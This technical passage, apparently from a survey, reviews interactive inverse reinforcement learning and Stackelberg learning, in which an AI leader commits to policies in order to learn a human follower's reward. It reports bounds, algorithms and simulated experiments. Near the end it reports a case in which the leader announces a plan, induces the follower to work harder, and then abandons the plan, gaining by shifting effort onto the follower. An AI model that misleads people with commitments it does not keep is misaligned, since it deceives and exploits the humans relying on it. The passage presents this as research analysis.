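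The example also shows that the ability to commit can matter even when both players want the same thing. Once the human has entered the side room by mistake, the AI would rather accept a loss of 1. If the human expected it to do this, they would make the mistake more often. With a perfect human, the AI doesn't need to commit to its half of the best joint policy, because it would never gain by changing it later.

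Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this problem can arise whenever a human's choice probabilities are proportional to a strictly increasing function of the values, not only under the Boltzmann rule. For any positive payment in the side room, a large enough prize elsewhere means that paying nothing in the side room gives a higher expected value at the start. With β = 1 and a payment of 1, the prize must exceed about 1.83.

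An ε-greedy human creates a different version of the problem by overestimating how well they will do later. Suppose the human can take a safe reward of 1 or enter a side room. The AI can commit to a side room that gives nothing, or to one that gives 2 for the right action and −15 for the wrong one. With ε = 0.2, the human picks the wrong action 10% of the time, so the risky room is worth 0.3 on average, which is better than the empty room once the human is inside. But before entering, the human expects to get 2 there and usually goes in, so the two players average only 0.37. If the AI commits to the empty room, the human usually takes the safe reward and the average is 0.9.

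Kleine Büning and colleagues don't prove a regret guarantee for their Bayesian algorithm. Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, prove one for a related game in which a leader learns how a fallible follower responds. Their leader estimates the follower's response rule from its actions and favours policies that could plausibly turn out well, and its average regret goes to zero. But this leader also observes its own reward, which differs from the follower's. In interactive IRL, the two players share a reward that the leader has to infer, so a leader that observed its own reward would already have that information.

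### Tests with simulated humans

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both learning algorithms on two kinds of problem, with a discount factor of 0.9. In Maze-Maker, the players move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid to collect three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. Only the human knows where the prizes are. At each step, the AI unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the human chooses a direction. If the human chooses a locked door, the cart stays where it is, and 20% of attempted moves send it to a random neighbouring cell. The 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining prizes give 392 states.

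The other problems had 200 states, four actions per player, and randomly generated rewards and transitions, with limits on how much each player could influence the next state.

In the tests with a perfect human, the AI observed the human's full response to each commitment and used the linear-programming algorithm. The researchers compared it with a standard IRL method that was given only the response to the first policy, which they chose at random. Averaged over five runs, the interactive AI's regret fell below the standard method's within a few episodes on both kinds of problem.

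In the other tests, the simulated human had β = 10, but the AI didn't know this value. The AI saw only the steps that occurred, and each episode ended with probability 0.1 at every step. Over ten runs, the Bayesian algorithm again had lower regret than a standard method. This time the standard method kept receiving new trajectories, but always from the first environment. The extra data improved its estimates, but less than data from new environments would have.

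The tests with the fallible human give a cleaner comparison, because both methods were Bayesian and kept receiving data. With the perfect human, the interactive AI had more responses to learn from and used a different inference method. Kleine Büning and colleagues report all these results as curves, without a table of final values.

They conclude that the AI cooperates better if it probes the human's responses intelligently. The tests support only the narrower claim that several environments are more informative than one. Both algorithms choose whatever looks best under the current estimate, so they vary the environment only because their estimates change. A comparison with an AI that picked a new policy at random in each episode would have shown whether the choice of environment mattered.

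### Larger problems and real people

In later work on environment design, Kleine Buening and colleagues made such a comparison. They used a continuous maze and three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), and changed the walls, the robots' bodies or the strength of gravity. Each method learned from 50 expert demonstrations, either all in one environment or spread across several. They then trained new policies on the estimated rewards and tested them in environments where the expert had never performed. In the table, 100 is the expert's level, 0 is a random policy's, and each ± gives the standard error.

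| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

The chosen environments had a higher average than the single environment on every task. They also had a higher average than random environments in the maze and with Swimmer, but the differences were small relative to the standard errors. Random environments did slightly better on the other two tasks, so much of the benefit comes from using varied environments. The expert acted alone, so these tests don't show how well an AI would cooperate while it was learning.

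*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if the AI wrongly assumes a joint reward. The paper compares its method, which learns the partner's reward separately from the AI's, with a cooperative baseline based on the work of Kleine Büning and colleagues and with a benchmark given both players' rewards.

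In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, where two units actually shared a reward, the cooperative baseline scored 18.9 and the benchmark 19.0. At a simulated crosswalk, a robot and a pedestrian had different destinations but both wanted to avoid a collision. The baseline scored −54.2 for the robot and −38.1 for the pedestrian, compared with −20.2 and −13.0 for the benchmark. Mao and colleagues' method came close to the benchmark in both tests.

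These scores are only indirect evidence about cooperation, because Mao and colleagues calculated both players' policies from the estimated rewards. A mistaken estimate therefore also changed how the simulated pedestrian walked, whereas a real pedestrian would have kept acting on their own goals. The method also relies on observing the AI's own reward during the interaction. In the StarCraft battle, that reward was the joint reward, so the task was easier than interactive IRL.

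The pedestrian was simulated too, and Kleine Büning and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. The 16 people who built houses with AssistanceZero did work with an AI that was uncertain about their goal, but it didn't announce a policy for them to respond to.

People may also struggle to work out what an AI has committed to. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest studying a human who sees only the AI's actions. The experiments in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) put real participants in a similar position. Some watched an AI and tried to infer its goal, and others acted alongside one without being told its goal.

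## How much of the reward the leader needs to learn

An AI that leads could aim to learn the reward exactly, learn it up to changes that never affect behaviour (such as rescaling), or learn only enough to choose a good commitment. The last aim can be much easier. In the three-room example, the AI could make the best commitment without learning exactly what B was worth.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) calls this last aim strategic identifiability. A learned reward is good enough if the best commitment under it is close to the best under the true reward. In the paper's model, two players with different rewards repeat a one-step game. The leader knows its own reward and has to learn the follower's. The follower sees the leader's mixture of actions and responds with Boltzmann-rational errors, and the leader knows the follower's reliability β. The paper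 evaluates only the commitment the leader settles on at the end, whereas the regret in the previous section counted every episode.

### A commitment that hides the follower's preferences

Suppose a follower prefers b₁ by 1 when the leader plays a₁, and b₂ by 1 when the leader plays a₂. If the leader plays a₁ with probability q, the follower's average preference for b₁ is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the follower picks b₁ with probability σ(β(2q − 1)). The table gives this probability at β = 1 for this follower, for one with the opposite preferences, and for one with no preferences.

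| Leader's commitment | This follower | Opposite preferences | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| a₁ three quarters of the time | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| a₁ always | 73% | 27% | 50% |

A million responses to the even mix would not distinguish these followers, but ten responses to a₁ would typically favour the first over its opposite by about 100 to 1.

The difference matters to a leader who wants the follower to pick b₁. The leader should play a₁ against the first follower and a₂ against the opposite one, which would get b₁ 73% of the time. If it guesses wrong about which follower it faces, it gets b₁ only 27% of the time. However it mixes the two actions, its success rates against the two followers add up to 100%. Against at least one of them, it therefore gets b₁ at most 50% of the time, which is at least 23 percentage points below the best possible rate.

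Bergerault and colleagues prove that every fixed commitment has this weakness. If the leader always plays a₁ with probability p, the follower might prefer b₁ by 1 − p after a₁ and b₂ by p after a₂. These two preferences cancel out, and so do those of a follower with the opposite preferences. No method that uses only responses to this commitment can guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss below a certain amount. That amount depends only on β, and even unlimited data doesn't reduce it.

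A single commitment can give the leader too few equations to work out the follower's reward. A follower with two actions reveals one number in response to each commitment, but its behaviour depends on two numbers, one for each leader action. A follower with n actions reveals n − 1 numbers per commitment, so a single commitment may be enough if the follower has many actions and its reward depends on only a few features.

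### Which errors matter

Let J(μ) be the leader's true payoff from committing to μ, and Ĵ(μ) the payoff it predicts from the learned reward. If μ* is the best commitment and μ̂ is the one that looks best, the leader's loss is

J(μ*) − J(μ̂) = [J(μ*) − Ĵ(μ*)] + [Ĵ(μ*) − Ĵ(μ̂)] + [Ĵ(μ̂) − J(μ̂)].

The middle term can't be positive, because μ̂ has the highest predicted payoff. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the prediction errors at μ* and μ̂. The leader knows its own reward, so these errors come only from mispredicting the follower's responses to those two commitments. Mispredicting the follower's response to any other commitment doesn't add to the loss.

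The leader doesn't know which commitment is μ*, so it still has to explore. Bergerault and colleagues show how much exploration this can take with a game in which the leader has d actions and wants the follower to pick b₂. The follower picks b₂ half the time after every action except one secret action, which makes b₂ slightly more likely. With d = 32 and 3,200 rounds, their construction sets that higher probability at about 51.2%. The leader can try each action only about 100 times, which is too few to detect the difference reliably.

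For a follower's reward with d features and K rounds of interaction, the worst-case expected loss is at least

(1/44) × R × √(d/K),

where R is the largest reward the leader can receive. The proof requires at least 32 features and at least four rounds per feature. In the example above, the bound is only 0.2% of R, but it shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many rounds.

### Choosing commitments for their information

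Their algorithm chooses commitments to learn about the follower.

1. Play a schedule of actions, calculated in advance, that tests every feature of the reward that can affect the follower's responses.
2. Find the reward that makes the responses so far most likely.
3. Commit to the mixture whose response should add the most to the information already collected. Observe the response and return to step 2.
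4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, choose the best commitment for the final estimate.

The algorithm uses Fisher information, which measures how well a response distinguishes nearby values of the reward. In the example with a₁ and a₂, the information about the strength of the follower's preference is proportional to (2q − 1)² times the product of the probabilities of b₁ and b₂. It is zero when the leader mixes a₁ and a₂ evenly. At β = 1, one response to a₁ provides about as much information as three responses to the mixture that plays a₁ three quarters of the time.

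Step 3 doesn't use the leader's own reward, so the algorithm learns about all the follower's responses, including some that may not matter to this leader. But the leader can reuse the same estimate if its own goals change.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final loss is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. This upper bound depends on K in the same way as the lower bound but is √d times larger, or 10 times larger for a reward with 100 features. They also state that the expected loss fully matches the lower bound, but this doesn't follow from their theorem, because the theorem's bound contains the factor d whatever probability of failure the leader accepts.

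In the guarantee, K also excludes the first step. The number of rounds this step needs grows with e^(2βS), where S is a limit on the size of the follower's reward weights. This factor is about 7 when βS is 1 and about 22,000 when βS is 5. A very reliable follower almost never picks its less preferred action, so the leader needs many rounds to learn how strong the preference is.

### Tests with simulated followers

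One experiment used a game in which only the leader's first action affects the follower. If the leader plays that action, the follower picks b₂ 88% of the time, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower picks b₂. Every other action guarantees the leader 0.75. The leader doesn't know the strength of the follower's preference for b₂, which is 1. It doesn't need to learn the exact value, because the first action is the best choice whenever the strength is above about 0.55.

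The active algorithm learned this quickly. Leaders that used random mixtures learned much more slowly, and the gap widened as the number of uninformative actions grew. A mixture that plays the first action a tenth of the time provides about 2% as much information per response as playing it every time.

The other main test simulated rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark based on recorded elephant movements. The rangers chose probabilities for 23 patrol routes, and the poachers responded by choosing one of 23 locations. The poachers' reward depended on three features: the value of a location, how much of the time rangers covered it, and the product of the two. During learning, the rangers' reward was the exact opposite of the poachers'.

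Over 50 runs with up to 1,600 poacher actions each, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative. Some alternatives had the advantage of observing players who had already reached an equilibrium, and the best of these came close to the active algorithm on the original task. The active algorithm's lead was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new goals, such as protecting particular areas, and no more data.

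This experiment was a mild test of the claim that one commitment can be insufficient. The poachers chose among 23 locations and their reward had only three unknown weights, so their responses to a single patrol mixture would generally reveal the whole reward, given enough data. The experiment therefore shows that varying the patrols can speed up learning, while the game with a₁ and a₂ shows that varying the commitment can be necessary. Learning was also easier because the simulated poachers followed the Boltzmann rule exactly and the learner knew how reliable they were.

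### What changes when the reward is joint

When both players share a reward, a fixed commitment can also keep the leader from learning what it needs to know, but the leader doesn't always need to distinguish followers whose responses look the same. Suppose that in the a₁ and a₂ example the follower's better response is worth ½ to both players and the worse one −½. Then a₁ and a₂ are equally good commitments against the first follower and against its opposite, so the leader loses nothing by not knowing which follower it faces. The same is true of the two games in Bergerault and colleagues' proof when the follower's reward is the joint reward.

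The problem returns in a different pair of games. In both, b₂ is always worth 0 to both players. In one game, b₁ is worth 1 to both players after a₁ and −1 after a₂, and in the other these values are reversed. The even mix again produces 50% in both games, but at β = 1 the right action earns an average of 0.73 per round and the wrong one −0.27.

The lower bound also holds here, with a different constant. In the game with the secret action, let b₂ be worth a small amount after that action and everything else be worth 0. The responses are as hard to tell apart as before, and a leader who fails to find the secret action loses an amount proportional to √(d/K)/β.

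The upper bound doesn't carry over without a further assumption. Suppose a₂ brings both players a bonus of 5 whatever the follower does. The follower compares b₁ with b₂ after seeing the commitment, so the bonus never affects its choice, and no number of experiments will reveal it. Similarly, the AI in the previous section couldn't tell from the person getting out of the car whether they preferred the café or the library. In the original model, missing the bonus is harmless because it goes only to the follower. With a joint reward, a leader who misses it could lose about 5 in every round.

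An AI could avoid this if it already knew the value of one response to each of its actions. For example, if it knew that both players always get 0 when the human does nothing, it could use the human's choices to learn the value of every other response relative to that 0.

### A human who covers for the leader's mistakes

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a joint reward. In each round the AI acts, and a human who knows the reward sees the action and gives the best response. The AI observes the response and a noisy measurement of the reward, so it has more information than in interactive IRL. In the worst case, the number of rounds the AI needs still grows exponentially with d, the number of known features, even though the reward is linear in those features, which usually makes learning easy.

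In the paper's example, the AI picks a direction a, and the human either lets it go ahead or takes over. If the AI goes ahead, both players receive θ · a, which is 1 when a matches the hidden direction θ and lower otherwise. If the human takes over, both receive 1 − Δ. A perfect human takes over whenever θ · a is below 1 − Δ, so every direction below that threshold produces the same response and the same reward.

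With Δ = 0.1, the human lets the AI go ahead for about one direction in seven if there are two dimensions, but for only about one in 30,000 if there are eleven. Zhao and colleagues call this the curse of expertise. They compare it to a self-driving car that makes aggressive lane changes and, because other drivers always get out of the way, never learns that these are dangerous.

To bring the average regret down to ε, the AI may need at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds, where d is the number of features. With 12 features, halving ε multiplies this number by 32. If the AI could also choose the human's action, halving ε would multiply the number of rounds it needs by only about four. An AI that saw the human's responses but not the reward would have less information than one that saw both, so it couldn't do better in the worst case.

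The human's help prevents the AI from learning, but it also limits how much the AI loses. In this example, the AI loses at most Δ per round, not counting the effort the human spends taking over.

A human who made mistakes would be easier to learn from. With Δ = 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 would let the AI go ahead 29% of the time when θ · a is 0 and 40% of the time when it is 0.5. The AI could use that difference to move towards the right direction. At β = 10 the figures are about 0.01% and 1.8%, so the AI would need far more observations. This is consistent with Bergerault and colleagues' result that the first step of their method takes much longer as β rises.

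Expert responses can also make learning very fast. If the joint reward is θ · (a + b), the human's best action is θ whatever the AI does, and θ is also the AI's best action, so one noiseless observation is enough. If the observations are noisy, the AI's total regret over T rounds grows as (log T)², compared with √T if it doesn't see the responses. In another example, the AI's best action is close to the human's, so the AI can search near the action it observes.

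Zhao and colleagues also describe a game in which the AI can learn the hidden direction in one round by doing nothing, because the human then points to it. A common family of algorithms, called "optimistic", never chooses this action. These algorithms take the action that could still earn the highest reward, and doing nothing never can, so they go through the exponentially slow search instead. The algorithm in the previous section that never stops halfway between the café and the library fails for a similar reason.

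### Choosing where to watch an expert

An AI that can choose the environment but doesn't have to help with the task at the same time can concentrate on learning. In the environment-design method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the AI picks the environment where its current estimate of the reward is likely to do worst. According to Villin and colleagues, that method has no theoretical guarantee and becomes computationally demanding, because the number of planning problems in each round grows with the number of rounds so far and the number of environments.

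Villin and colleagues propose a rule that needs less computation and comes with a guarantee. The learner first watches the expert in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide its choices. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward where its estimate is least certain. It measures this with the same kind of information as the Stackelberg algorithm and reuses policies it has already computed.

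After n demonstrations, the loss in the worst available environment is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of available environments affects only the length of the opening phase. For other environments, the bound has an extra term that remains however many demonstrations are collected, because these environments may depend on parts of the reward that never affected the expert's behaviour in the available ones.

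The losses of order 1/n and 1/√K aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Villin and colleagues measure how well a policy based on the learned reward serves the expert's own objective. The best policy for the true reward maximises that objective, so small errors around it have only a second-order effect, and an estimation error of 1/√n causes a loss of about 1/n. In the Stackelberg game, a small error in predicting the follower can change the leader's payoff in direct proportion.

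The experiments used simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method collected 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the loss in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of environments differed about equally in what they revealed about the reward. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs had much more in common than others.

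| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an opening phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Most of the improvement in the evenly different sets came from using more than one environment. Choosing which environments to use mattered more in the mixed sets, where some were largely redundant. The opening phase, which the proof requires, gave no benefit here.

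With a set of 100 random mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting each maze in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable. An AI meant to help while it learns would lose a lot of reward by gathering information this way, because nobody can get any reward in those mazes.

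### Correcting the model midway

*When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) shows that a better model of the follower can hurt the leader when the leader updates its model partway through a task. In the cases so far, a better model has always helped the leader or at least done no harm.

In one of their examples, two players push a number towards zero over five steps. Each is penalized for the number's distance from zero and for its own effort. The leader announces a plan for all five steps, the follower responds, and after three steps the leader makes a new plan for the last two. A leader with a wrong model assumes the follower's penalty for effort is about half its true size. It therefore plans a first push of 2.3 instead of 4.6, and the follower compensates with a push of 13.4 instead of 7.5.

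Costs in this example are proportional to the square of the number's distance from zero when the plan is made, so the published figures also give the approximate cost of starting with the wrong model and correcting it after three steps.

| Model for the first three steps | Model for the rest | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1,494 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1,391 |
| Wrong | True | about 1,380 |

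The correction reduces the cost slightly, but having started with the wrong model reduces it more. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that when players commit to plans in this way, the true model always gives the lowest remaining cost from any position at the time of the update. However, the true model doesn't always lead to the best position.

The wrong model's lower cost depends on the leader abandoning its announced plan. With that model, the leader announced that it would push the number slightly away from zero in the last two steps, so the follower worked harder from the start. The leader then pushed the number towards zero instead. If the leader had kept to its original plan in both cases, the cost would have been about 1,650 with the true model and about 1,920 with the wrong one. A follower who expected the change of plan would have had less reason to work so hard.

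A wrong model can also help when the leader follows a consistent rule that depends on the current state. In a second example, the leader overestimated the follower's willingness to work and did almost nothing, and its loss was 299 instead of 347. With the true model, the leader chose each step's rule while treating its later rules as fixed, so it couldn't commit to staying passive throughout. The wrong model kept it mostly passive anyway, which had the same effect as that commitment.

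These cases are exceptions. In 1,000 simulated encounters for each comparison, a leader tried to avoid collisions with a follower that was tracking it, avoiding it or ignoring it. When the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader, a leader with a wrong model of the follower sometimes did best. On average, however, the true model came closest to the best result, and wrong models did much worse. A leader that updated its model during the encounter did nearly as well as one given the true model.

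In both worked examples, the leader gains by shifting effort onto a follower whose costs it doesn't share. The leader can't gain this way when the reward is joint and the human always best-responds, because an AI with the true model already achieves the best joint value.

If the human makes mistakes, a wrong model of the reward can help even when the human and the AI share that reward. In the previous section's example of the prize and the side room, the planner that knew the true reward always paid 1 in the side room, although at β = 1 it would have earned more by paying nothing from the start. An AI that wrongly believed the payment did harm would pay nothing and so do better. If each time it discovered its error only once the human was in the side room, and then paid, the average reward would rise further, from 2.86 to 2.91, but only until the human came to expect the payment.
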